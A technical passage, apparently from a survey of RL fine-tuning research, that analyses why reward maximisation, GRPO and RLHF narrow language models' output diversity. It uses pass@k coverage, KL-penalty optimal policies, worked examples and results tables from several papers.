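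Coverage and variety also diverge in the paper by Chen, Liang and colleagues on training for more varied reasoning, which lists pass@16 as a diversity measure beside Self-BLEU. Pass@16 and an AI judge's diversity rating ranked two weakened versions of the paper's method in opposite order. The version that no longer tied the credit for variety to correctness got a diversity rating of 2.47 and a pass@16 of 60.73%. The version without the method's group-level measure of variety got a lower diversity rating of 1.92 but a higher pass@16 of 62.84%.

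All this assumes that the model samples each response independently. Variety can raise coverage directly if the attempts are coordinated. Suppose algebra always solves a problem and geometry never does. A model that chooses between them with equal probability has p = 0.5, so two independent attempts give a coverage of 0.75. If the developer tells the model to try each method once, coverage is 1.

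When attempts tend to succeed or fail together, extra attempts help less. *UpSkill* (2026), which trains a model to produce structured variety, estimates the effective number of attempts as roughly k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the actual number of attempts and ρ is the correlation between their successes. With sixteen attempts and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is four.

### Why coverage can fall while accuracy rises

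Suppose a base model solves each of two problems with probability 0.2. After training, the model solves the first with probability 0.9 and never solves the second. The average coverage is:

| k | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 0.972 | 0.500 |

The trained model is more than twice as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model has higher coverage from k = 4 onward. The base model will eventually solve both problems, while more attempts don't help the trained model with the second. Researchers often plot coverage against k for models before and after training, and here the two curves cross between k = 3 and k = 4. Dragoi and colleagues describe such crossings as a recurring result in comparisons of RLVR models with their base models.

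The example doesn't specify how varied the correct responses are. The base model might use the same words every time it solves the first problem. Suppose training had raised p to 0.9 on both problems but left only one correct response to each. The trained model would have no variety among its correct responses to either problem, yet its coverage would be higher than the base model's at every k.

For any k, coverage on a problem rises with p, so average coverage can fall after training only if p has fallen on at least one problem. But p can fall on some problems without lowering the average, because gains on others can offset the loss. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, therefore also track which problems become solvable and which stop being solvable during training. A fall in the average can also hide problems that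 the model has newly learned to solve.

For a given average accuracy, coverage is highest when success is spread evenly over the problems. Dragoi and colleagues compare a model that solves every problem with probability 0.5 to one that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but at k = 4 the first has a coverage of 0.94, while the second stays at 0.50. When k is above one, coverage therefore depends on how success is spread across problems. The spread of responses to a single problem affects coverage only by changing p, the probability that one response solves that problem.

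That effect can be large when a model's most likely answer to a problem is wrong, because spreading probability over other answers may raise p, the chance that a single sample is correct, from zero. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that for a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They attribute this to the greater diversity of samples at high temperatures. Suppose a higher temperature lowers p from 0.95 to 0.70 on an easy problem and raises it from 0 to 0.05 on a hard one. Average pass@1 falls from 0.475 to 0.375, but average pass@100 rises from 0.50 to almost 1.

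Klypa and Cherednichenko observed a similar trade-off when they fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions. Replacing the ordinary loss with one they designed raised coverage on GSM8K from 81.7% to 88.0% but lowered the average success rate from 60.1% to 46.8%. They interpret this as more diverse exploration, which is plausible. The two figures establish that p rose on some problems and fell on others, but they don't show whether the model used more methods on any one problem.

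### Guesses, wrong reasoning and the choice of k

Guessing can produce high coverage with enough attempts. A model that picks at random among four options has p = 0.25, so its coverage is 0.99 with sixteen attempts. *INFUSER* (2026) excludes multiple-choice tests from its coverage curves for this reason.

Short numerical answers can cause the same problem. Dragoi and colleagues tested models on probability questions whose correct answers took only about 30 different values. The model before reinforcement learning reached a coverage of 1 with 8,192 attempts, but guessing uniformly at random among 30 values would reach about 0.99 with 128. Brown and colleagues point out that any model that gives every possible text some probability would reach perfect coverage with unlimited attempts.

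Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ to reduce the influence of lucky guesses. It is the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the responses are correct. On a harder version of the probability questions, the model before reinforcement learning had the highest coverage at large k, but its Cover@τ dropped sharply at a threshold of only 0.025, so much of its advantage came from problems it rarely solved. Those rare successes may include both lucky guesses and answers reached by sound methods that the model seldom uses, and Cover@τ can't distinguish between them.

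A correct final answer can also follow from wrong reasoning. Suppose 1% of a model's responses solve a problem properly and another 5% reach the right number through an error. Coverage with 32 attempts is 0.86, but it would be 0.28 if only sound solutions counted. Dragoi and colleagues mention a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@k, which requires both the reasoning and the final answer to be correct, but the method used to check the reasoning can also be wrong.

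Large values of k also make coverage insensitive to changes on most problems. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.05, coverage with 256 attempts stays above 0.999. If p falls from 0.002 to 0.001, it drops from 0.40 to 0.23. Chen, Zheng and colleagues express this through the derivative of coverage with respect to p, k(1 − p)^(k−1), which becomes tiny once p is well above 1/k. A result at k = 256 therefore depends mainly on problems that the model solves less than about once in a hundred attempts. Estimates for those problems are noisy because they rest on few or no correct responses.

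*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of k between 2 and 32 because larger ones add noise and reward repeated guessing. However, a test with k in this range will usually miss rare but valid solutions. For example, a solution with a probability of 0.001 appears in only about 3% of sets of 32 responses.

On an easy test set, coverage can be near its maximum even at a small k, which leaves little room for models to differ. Errors in the test set may also lower that maximum. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct didn't reach full coverage on GSM8K because one of the reference answers was wrong.

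### Combining coverage with Self-BLEU

Self-BLEU and coverage can each be high or low independently of the other. For sixteen attempts at one geometry problem, the four combinations might look like this:

| | High coverage | Low coverage |
|---|---|---|
| High Self-BLEU | The same correct proof every time | The same wrong proof every time |
| Low Self-BLEU | Differently worded attempts, several of them correct | Differently worded attempts, all wrong |

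The graph colourings from GPT-5.6 Sol belong in the upper left. d'Aliberti and colleagues didn't compute Self-BLEU, but most of the final answers were identical, so they would overlap heavily. The second problem in the crossing example would belong in the upper right if the trained model always repeated the same mistake.

The Pythia pretrained models are plausible examples for the lower row. In tests by Klypa and Cherednichenko, Pythia-12B was among the models with a low Self-BLEU on short stories, although its Self-BLEU on mathematics or programs could be different. Brown and colleagues found that the much smaller Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one response but had a coverage of 57% with 10,000. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, no Pythia model solved any problem in 10,000 attempts.

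Suppose training moves a model from the lower left of the table to the upper left, so that its answers become more alike in wording while coverage stays high. A user who needs one correct proof is no worse off, but a user who wants to compare proofs may no longer get different ones. To check whether they still differ, an evaluator has to compare the correct responses with one another.

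## Why would maximising a reward narrow the distribution?

A policy could become narrower because a narrow distribution scores highest on the training objective, or because training ends at a narrow distribution even though a broader one would score just as well. Both explanations have support, but for different rewards. If the reward ranks good responses against one another and the KL penalty is weak, the best possible policy is narrow. If all correct responses get the same reward, dropping some of them doesn't improve the score, so any narrowing must come from the model's limits or the way training works.

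### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty, every distribution over correct responses reaches the maximum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, examines how a KL penalty breaks this tie. With the penalty, exactly one policy is best:

π*(y) = base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

base(y) is the probability of response y under the base model, which is both the starting policy for reinforcement learning and the reference for the penalty. Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula is a standard result that follows from writing the objective for an arbitrary policy q as β × [log Z − KL(q ‖ π*)]. Only the KL divergence depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero when q equals π*.

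Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another gives the ratio between them:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = base(y₁) / base(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

Two responses with the same reward keep the probability ratio they had in the base model. If their rewards differ, the exponential factor shifts that ratio towards the higher-reward response, and the factor grows quickly as β shrinks. At β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by about 7 and a gap of 0.5 by about 22,000.

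For a binary reward, the best policy approaches the filtered model as β goes to zero. The filtered model is the base model conditioned on correctness. It gives each correct response its base probability divided by the base model's accuracy, and gives wrong responses zero probability. Sampling from it is equivalent to sampling from the base model and discarding the wrong responses. Of all the policies that are always correct, it has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

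In Dymetman's example, a base model gives five possible answers with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three are correct. The filtered model gives those three 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Now change the example by grading the correct answers 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 instead of giving each of them 1. The formula yields these shares, in per cent:

| Reward | β | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Both wrong answers |
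|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 10.0 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 50.0 |
| Binary | 1 | 14.6 | 32.2 | 26.3 | 26.9 |
| Binary | 0.1 | 20.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 0.0 |
| Binary | 0.02 | 20.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 0.0 |
| Graded | 1 | 15.9 | 31.6 | 23.4 | 29.2 |
| Graded | 0.1 | 48.7 | 39.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Graded | 0.02 | 98.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At β = 0.02, the policy trained with the graded reward almost always gives the correct answer that was rarest in the base model, although that answer's reward is just 0.1 above the next highest. The chance that two correct samples differ is 0.64 under the binary reward and 0.03 under the graded one. But grading doesn't always narrow the policy, and at β = 0.2 this chance is still 0.64 under the graded reward. Because the highest grade goes to a rare answer, lowering β first makes the correct answers' shares more even, and then makes that answer dominate.

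The formula predicts that narrowing depends on whether the best responses tie for the highest reward. Preference rewards almost never produce ties, so with a weak penalty the best policy gives nearly all its probability to the highest-scoring response. A reward that checks only the final answer gives all correct responses the same score, so they keep their relative probabilities. A reward for the share of tests passed can take many values, but programs that pass every test still tie, and only those that fail some tests lose probability. The number of values a reward can take is therefore a poor guide to how much it should narrow a policy.

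GRPO can magnify small gaps further, because it divides them by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group consists of the three correct answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, their advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The update then lowers the probability of the answer with a reward of 0.8, even though it is correct. With a binary reward, the only update from the same group would come from the penalty.

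Comparing rewards at the same β can mislead, because the effect of β depends on how good the base model is. Dymetman calculates that, under a binary reward, a base model that is right 10% of the time needs a β of about 0.23 for the best policy to be right 90% of the time, while one that is right half the time needs a β of about 0.45. He suggests setting a target accuracy and deriving β from it.

GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings define a target with one dominant kind of response, so even a perfect optimiser would produce a narrow policy. The exponential factor causes this when rewards differ and β is small, and imbalances in the base model cause it when rewards are equal. For example, if algebra and geometry earn the same reward and the base model uses algebra a thousand times as often, so does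 the best policy, whatever the value of β. To make the two equally likely, the reward for geometry would have to be higher by β × log 1,000, or about 0.35 at β = 0.05.

When rewards are equal, this explains why training doesn't add variety, but not why variety would fall. A policy that keeps the 1,000 to 1 ratio is exactly as narrow among its correct responses as the base model was. It is narrower overall only because training has removed the wrong responses, as intended.

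### When the model cannot represent the best policy

The formula assumes that the policy can be any distribution at all. A neural network can produce only some distributions, and Dymetman argues that this limit can turn a binary reward into a cause of narrowing. For two policies, the difference in the objective is

(difference in accuracy) − β × (difference in KL divergence from the base model)

As β shrinks, accuracy outweighs everything else. In the five-answer example, one policy could be correct 93% of the time and have nearly the same proportions as the filtered model, while a second could be correct 98% of the time but give 88% of its probability to the third answer. The second policy scores higher when β is below about 0.06.

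The filtered model itself would beat both if the network could represent it, but this is hard because the network would need the right probabilities at every point where correct responses branch. Repeating one correct response is easy, since the network only has to learn a single next token at each step. Dymetman therefore expects a small β to push a limited model towards a few memorised responses, though he presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

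He illustrates this with a model small enough for exact calculation. Each response consists of three symbols, each of them 0, 1 or 2, and is correct if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible responses are correct, and the base model produces a correct response about 35% of the time. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so the third can't depend directly on the first. At β = 0.2, training left 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, whereas the filtered model would give about 49% to the six other correct responses, such as 010. At β = 0.1, 97% was on 000 alone. Training from eight different random base models gave the same overall pattern.

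Limited capacity explains part of this result. A policy with no memory of the first symbol can't give all nine correct responses their proper probabilities without also producing incorrect ones. Dymetman points out that such a policy can get much closer to the filtered model, but the closest one by KL divergence is correct only 39% of the time. In this example, the policy must lose some variety to become accurate.

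Capacity doesn't explain the last step, from three responses to one. A policy that chooses the first symbol at random and copies it twice is always correct. If it chooses that symbol with the right probabilities, it is also closer to the base model than a policy that always writes 000, so it scores higher on the same objective. The limited model could represent this policy, but training did not produce it.

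Dymetman reports a similar failure in a policy with enough memory to represent the filtered model. When β was small, gradient ascent from the base model still produced a policy that put nearly all its probability on a single response, because the strong push towards correctness early in training had already concentrated it there. The collapse was much milder when training started from a policy already trained with a moderate β. Since the starting point changed the outcome, the collapse was caused by the path training took, not by the objective or limited capacity.

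### How training favours the likeliest correct answer

Lochab and colleagues explain how GRPO with a binary reward and no KL penalty can narrow a policy. Suppose a policy gives correct solution X with probability 0.4 and correct solution Y with probability 0.05, and spreads the remaining probability over hundreds of wrong answers. In a group of eight samples, X appears 3.2 times on average and Y appears 0.4 times. Every correct sample in the group has the same advantage, so X receives eight times as much total reinforcement as Y on average.

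To see what this does to the probabilities, they model the policy as a softmax with a separate adjustable score for each solution. The expected change in log(π(X)/π(Y)) from one update is then

η × A⁺ × K × (π(X) − π(Y))

where η is the learning rate, A⁺ is the advantage of a correct sample and K is the group size. The change is positive whenever X is more likely than Y. It also grows with the gap between them, so an early lead compounds.

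Y can even become less likely in absolute terms, although every sample of it earns the full reward. With the probabilities above, a small exact gradient step that raises X's probability by 1.3% lowers Y's by about 0.6%. The step increases both scores, but X's increases so much more that Y's probability falls when the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Training reinforces a solution less often as it becomes rarer. A solution with a probability of 0.01 appears in only about 8% of groups of eight samples.

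Lochab and colleagues tested this account on a softmax policy with only 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, so that they could observe every probability during training. They ran GRPO five times from each of three starting points:

| Starting ratio of the correct outputs | Which one became dominant | Entropy among correct outputs after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The likeliest, in all five runs | 16% of the maximum |
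| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The likeliest, in all five runs | 32% of the maximum |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | The first in three runs, each of the others in one | Not stated |

A split of 91:6:3 has about 33% of the maximum entropy. When the three correct outputs started with equal probability, chance differences in the samples put one ahead, and training then amplified it. The total probability of the correct outputs stayed high in every case, so the run would have looked successful to someone who tracked only single-sample accuracy.

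Unlike the entries in a list of 20 scores, a language model's solutions share tokens and parameters, so an update that reinforces one algebraic proof also changes the probability of other algebraic proofs, and perhaps of geometric ones. But at the token where two methods diverge, the policy is again a softmax over a few options, and the same arithmetic applies. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works in isolation, but it doesn't measure how strong the effect is in a large network, where each update is small and clipping limits it further.

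### Does the objective force the drift?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the objective itself. An outcome here is the final result of a response, such as its answer, and many different responses can lead to the same outcome. The average reward is the sum of each outcome's reward times its probability, so outcomes that are already common count for more. For a softmax policy that follows the exact gradient, with no sampling noise, they derive

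rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is the probability of an outcome and a is its advantage. If outcomes i and j have the same positive advantage, the more likely one pulls ahead. Sampling noise is therefore needed only to break an exact tie. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable for any policy that maximises average reward, whatever the exploration strategy or the optimisation algorithm.

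A different update rule for the same objective contradicts this conclusion. It multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηA), where A is the response's advantage, and rescales the results to sum to one. This also increases the average reward, but two responses with equal rewards grow by the same factor. If X and Y start at 0.4 and 0.05, their ratio stays at 8 to 1. With a binary reward, repeating the update leads to the filtered model. The drift must therefore come from the parametrisation. An ordinary gradient step changes each response's softmax score in proportion to that response's current probability.

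Sinha and colleagues write in their abstract that the log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly with the difference in their rewards. That is true of the multiplicative update, which leaves the ratio unchanged when the rewards are equal. But under the equation in their paper, which fits ordinary gradient training, the ratio can change even between equally rewarded outcomes.

Sampling noise would still be a problem with the multiplicative update. No one can compute the advantage of every possible response, so a training run has to estimate the update from a few samples. For the solution with a probability of 0.01, an estimate from eight samples would have to be zero in 92% of groups and at least twelve times too large in the others to be right on average. The solution's probability would fluctuate instead of declining steadily, and it could still vanish by chance alone.

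Under a binary reward, common algorithms can narrow a policy even though the objective doesn't require it. If the reward instead scores some correct responses higher than others and the KL penalty is weak, the best policy is narrow whichever algorithm is used.

### What falling entropy indicates

Lochab and colleagues summarise *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) as attributing the loss of entropy to a positive covariance between a token's probability and its advantage. In other words, entropy falls when the tokens that already have a high probability under the policy are also the ones that lead to reward.

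For a small multiplicative update, the change in entropy is approximately −η times the covariance of log p and A, where η is the step size, p is a token's probability and A is its advantage. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If only the first leads to a correct answer, the advantages are +0.4, −0.6 and −0.6, the covariance is about 0.23 and entropy falls. If only the third leads to a correct answer, the advantages are −0.1, −0.1 and +0.9, the covariance is about −0.14 and entropy rises. A model that is usually right when it is confident will therefore lose entropy during training, although correct answers from unlikely tokens raise it.

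Entropy can fall when a model loses wrong answers as well as when it loses correct ones. In the five-answer example, entropy falls from 1.57 in the base model to 1.05 in the filtered model, although the correct answers keep exactly the same proportions relative to one another. A fall in entropy therefore does not prove that a policy has lost any correct solutions.

Cui and colleagues propose restraining updates on tokens with high covariance, for example with a KL penalty. Lochab and colleagues compared this penalty with plain GRPO on three models trained on competition mathematics. With the penalty, average pass@64 was higher on two models (81.7% against 79.7%, and 70.3% against 68.4%) but lower on the third (74.0% against 74.8%). They also measured the share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that appear in no other correct solution to the same problem. This share was 0.174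 with the penalty and 0.182 with plain GRPO, so restraining the loss of entropy did not make the correct solutions more varied.

Another common remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the reward. This has the same effect as a KL penalty towards a reference that gives every response equal probability, so the formula for the best policy applies again. All correct responses become equally likely, but each wrong response keeps a small probability, and in language there are vastly more wrong responses than correct ones. With ten correct responses, a billion wrong ones and a bonus coefficient of 0.05, about 17% of the probability would go to wrong responses. Lochab and colleagues state that a small enough coefficient removes wrong responses completely, but by the formula their probability approaches zero only as the coefficient does.

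When all the responses in a group are correct, as can happen on easy problems, an entropy bonus is the only thing that moves the policy, partly towards wrong responses. Lochab and colleagues tried four coefficients for the bonus on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the best one raised average pass@64 only from 81.85% to 82.04%. Their own training method evens out the probabilities of only the correct responses.

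### Dividing the reward by frequency

If common outcomes get too much reinforcement because they are common, one possible correction is to divide their reward by their frequency. Sinha and colleagues call this inverse probability scaling and build it into GRPO. The trainer divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's share of the group of sampled responses, with a lower limit on the share to prevent extreme values.

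For example, suppose a group of eight samples contains correct answer X five times, correct answer Y once and two wrong answers. Each X gets a reward of 1/(5/8) = 1.6 and Y gets 1/(1/8) = 8, so both answers receive 8 in total. The group's average reward is 2. After GRPO subtracts this average, the five samples of X have slightly negative advantages even though they are correct, and Y has a large positive one.

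In theory, training with this scaling stops changing the distribution once each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. With a binary reward, the probability is then split evenly among the correct outcomes. In the five-answer example, the answers graded 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 would have probabilities of about 37%, 33% and 30%, whereas at β = 0.02 the first answer has nearly all the probability.

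Proportional shares are less attractive when many poor outcomes get partial credit. If one program passes all its tests and a hundred others each pass a tenth of them, the perfect program gets only about 9% of the probability. A strict check would avoid this by giving no reward to programs that fail even one test.

Sinha and colleagues tested inverse probability scaling on HypoSpace, a benchmark where each problem has a known, finite set of valid answers. They trained language models with a KL penalty towards the pretrained model and measured what share of the valid answers appeared in the samples. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the method raised this share from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% on Boolean programs. The gains were consistent across five random seeds.

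The method needs a way to tell when two responses have the same outcome. That is easy when the answer is a graph, but a typical mathematics problem has one correct final answer. All correct responses therefore count as one outcome, and the scaling does nothing to preserve different methods of reaching it. A small experiment in the same paper illustrates this on a grid with two equally rewarded goals, where 35 paths led to one goal and 7 to the other. A policy trained with GRPO went almost only to the first goal, even with an entropy bonus. With the scaling, the policy went to both goals about equally often, but still used only a few of the paths to each.

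The frequency estimates are also noisy. On the causal graphs, the share of valid answers found ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the group size and the lower limit, and larger groups weren't reliably better.

### Replacing the KL penalty

The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, KL(policy ‖ base), which averages over samples from the policy. The forward version, KL(base ‖ policy), averages over samples from the base model, so it is large when the policy has almost stopped giving responses that the base model gives often. Many researchers therefore describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering", and expect a forward penalty to preserve diversity.

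The best possible policies under forward and reverse KL differ less than these names suggest. With a forward penalty, the best policy gives response y a probability of β × base(y) / (c − r(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. Correct responses with equal rewards again keep the base model's proportions. In the graded version of the five-answer example at β = 0.02, the first answer gets about 93% of the probability, compared with 98.5% under reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues likewise argue that how many kinds of response remain depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the size of reward differences relative to the base model's probabilities, not on the direction of the KL divergence.

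The direction of the penalty could matter more during training. A forward penalty uses responses from the base model, so it still raises the probability of a correct solution after the policy has nearly stopped producing it. This counteracts the loss of solutions that are too rare to appear in a group of responses sampled from the policy.

Forward KL also allows training directly towards the filtered model. Reverse KL doesn't, because it is infinite for any policy that gives a wrong response a nonzero probability, and language models always do. Dymetman describes experiments that he, Kruszewski and colleagues ran with a range of divergences between forward and reverse KL. Those closer to forward KL gave more diversity but somewhat lower accuracy.

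Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, compared several penalties in training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, to write database queries. They trained it on a dataset called Bird and also tested it on Spider, a second set of query problems, and on six sets of mathematics problems. One of the penalties was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average. The first column gives accuracy when the model always picks the likeliest token, and the others give coverage, all in per cent:

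| Penalty | Bird, single answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| None (GRPO) | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, the runs with reverse and forward KL penalties had practically the same coverage, and both did better than the run with no penalty. Coverage was therefore lower without reverse KL, which is evidence against Li and colleagues' argument that reverse KL is the main cause of narrowing. The forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties had a clear advantage only on problems unlike those used in training, where they preserved abilities that were partly lost with reverse KL or no penalty.

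The runs also differed in more than the divergence. In the forward and Jensen–Shannon runs, Li and colleagues first sampled eight responses per problem from the starting model. They applied the penalty only to problems where at least six of the eight were correct, using the stored correct responses, and trained on the remaining problems with the reward alone. The penalty therefore trained the model on its own correct solutions, which could preserve coverage whichever divergence was used. In another Jensen–Shannon run, they applied both the reward and the penalty to every problem. Pass@16 on Bird then rose to 76.6%, above its level before training, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4%, below that of GRPO without a penalty.

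## Do rewards learned from preferences make outputs more alike?

A reward learned from preferences almost never gives two outputs the same score, so training on it with a weak KL penalty should make a model's outputs less diverse. As predicted, in summarisation experiments, a model's summaries of the same post become much more alike in wording and meaning after training on a preference reward. The effect on wording is smaller for open-ended instructions, where one early experiment found no effect.

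### The first careful test

Earlier papers had reported higher Self-BLEU after RLHF, but only in particular settings. Kirk and colleagues were the first to compare the stages of training systematically. Their experiments are from 2023 and are now dated. They mainly used LLaMA 7B, which they trained with PPO, a predecessor of GRPO that uses a second network to estimate how much better or worse a response is than expected.

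They first fine-tuned the pretrained model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then used one reward model in two ways. In RLHF, they trained the supervised model with PPO to raise its summaries' reward scores. In best-of-16, they sampled sixteen summaries from the supervised model and kept the one with the highest score. Best-of-16 uses the same reward without training the model further, so it can help separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the training.

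EAD measured diversity in wording, embedding distance measured diversity in meaning, and a third score used natural language inference (NLI). For the NLI score, a separate model predicts whether a sentence from one response entails or contradicts a sentence from another. Contradictions raise the score and entailments lower it.

For LLaMA, RLHF greatly reduced the first two measures among summaries of the same post, while the NLI score hardly differed. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, an older family of open models. Each cell gives the supervised model's diversity, then that of the RLHF model:

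| OPT model | Wording, same post | Meaning, same post | Wording, different posts | Meaning, different posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 0.81 → 0.15 | 0.50 → 0.15 | 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.73 → 0.63 |
| 350 million | 0.80 → 0.15 | 0.46 → 0.12 | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.73 → 0.71 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.81 → 0.13 | 0.48 → 0.15 | 0.87 → 0.86 | 0.73 → 0.68 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.80 → 0.16 | 0.45 → 0.13 | 0.87 → 0.86 | 0.74 → 0.70 |
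| 6.7 billion | 0.79 → 0.07 | 0.45 → 0.06 | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.73 → 0.73 |

Sixteen identical copies of a short summary would have an EAD of about 0.06, because only one in sixteen n-grams would be new. The largest RLHF model had an EAD of 0.07, so it was writing almost the same summary every time. Unlike with LLaMA, the NLI score also fell sharply at this size, from 0.06 to −1.54.

Across different posts, the largest OPT model lost no diversity on any of the three measures, even though it had converged on one summary for each post. For LLaMA, Kirk and colleagues found a small loss across posts, which they describe as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF makes a model's text more uniform whatever the input. The OPT result doesn't support this, so the evidence for narrowing across prompts is much weaker than for narrowing on a single prompt.

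LLaMA's best-of-16 summaries were better than its RLHF summaries, as judged by GPT-4. They were also about as diverse across posts as the supervised model's summaries, or more so, in both wording and meaning. Using the reward model therefore doesn't by itself explain why RLHF reduced diversity across posts. But RLHF had its large effect on diversity among summaries of a single post, and Kirk and colleagues don't report that measure for best-of-16.

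Best-of-n selection narrows the distribution somewhat, but only up to a limit. Suppose the supervised model has 1,000 equally likely summaries of a post, all with different scores. Two independent best-of-16 picks would match about eight times as often as two ordinary samples, as if only about 120 equally likely summaries remained. PPO has no such limit and can keep narrowing the distribution until one summary is left.

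When Kirk and colleagues tried values of β, the weight on the KL penalty, from 0.01 to 1, higher values gave less diverse summaries of a single post and generally worse summaries. The theory predicts the opposite, since the best policy approaches the supervised model as β grows. PPO probably ended far from the best policy in these runs, but the paper doesn't explain why.

In initial experiments on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity among LLaMA models that other researchers had trained. They suspected that their diversity measures were at fault, because these suit short texts. RLHF had also made the responses longer, which complicates the comparison.

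### The same comparison on newer models

Sun and colleagues confirmed the result for summaries and, unlike the earlier experiment, also found narrowing on instructions. They trained four open models with PPO on the Reddit summaries and on UltraFeedback, a set of instructions where GPT-4's scores determine which response counts as preferred. Each cell compares the supervised model with the same model after plain RLHF. Higher Self-BLEU and higher embedding similarity both mean less diversity:

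| Task | Model | Self-BLEU | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Gemma-2B | 0.13 → 0.34 | 0.54 → 0.70 |
| Summaries | Gemma-7B | 0.17 → 0.44 | 0.54 → 0.76 |
| Summaries | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.17 → 0.40 | 0.55 → 0.70 |
| Summaries | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.18 → 0.32 | 0.56 → 0.67 |
| Instructions | Gemma-2B | 0.29 → 0.31 | 0.68 → 0.77 |
| Instructions | Gemma-7B | 0.23 → 0.27 | 0.64 → 0.73 |
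| Instructions | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.25 → 0.36 | 0.65 → 0.78 |
| Instructions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.77 |

Both scores rose in all eight comparisons. Self-BLEU rose by 80% to 160% on summaries but by only 7% to 44% on instructions. Embedding similarity still rose clearly on instructions, so measuring only wording would underestimate the loss of diversity. The preferred responses in UltraFeedback are about eight times as long as the summaries, which makes Self-BLEU hard to compare between the two tasks.

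It isn't clear why Kirk and colleagues saw no difference on instructions when Sun and colleagues did. The two papers used different models, prompts and sources of preferences. Both used embedding similarity as one of their measures, so the choice of measure is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The two papers' results on the KL penalty also conflict. When Sun and colleagues raised β from 0.05 to 0.075 on Gemma-2B, diversity increased and the reward score fell, as the theory predicts. Llama-3.2-3B, the only model they trained with a β of 0.1, also had the smallest rise in Self-BLEU on summaries. But they tested a much narrower range of β than the earlier experiment, which went up to 1.

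### What a curiosity bonus recovers

Sun and colleagues tried to reduce the narrowing with a curiosity bonus. A small network takes the language model's internal representation of the text so far and the token the model has just chosen, and predicts the next representation. The bonus is the size of the prediction error. As the network learns to predict common continuations, the bonus for them shrinks, which encourages the model to try others. The model receives the bonus only when it chooses a token other than the most probable one, which happens for about 20% of tokens.

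They compared this with the penalty on similarity between samples, which works on whole responses. The last two columns give the change in reward score relative to plain RLHF:

| Task | Model | Self-BLEU, similarity penalty | Self-BLEU, curiosity | Reward, similarity penalty | Reward, curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Gemma-2B | 0.31 | 0.26 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Summaries | Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.41 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
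| Summaries | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.34 | +0.03 |
| Summaries | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.34 | 0.25 | +0.21 | +0.16 |
| Instructions | Gemma-2B | 0.35 | 0.29 | +0.21 | +0.11 |
| Instructions | Gemma-7B | 0.25 | 0.24 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Instructions | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.33 | 0.31 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Instructions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.29 | 0.25 | −0.13 | +0.08 |

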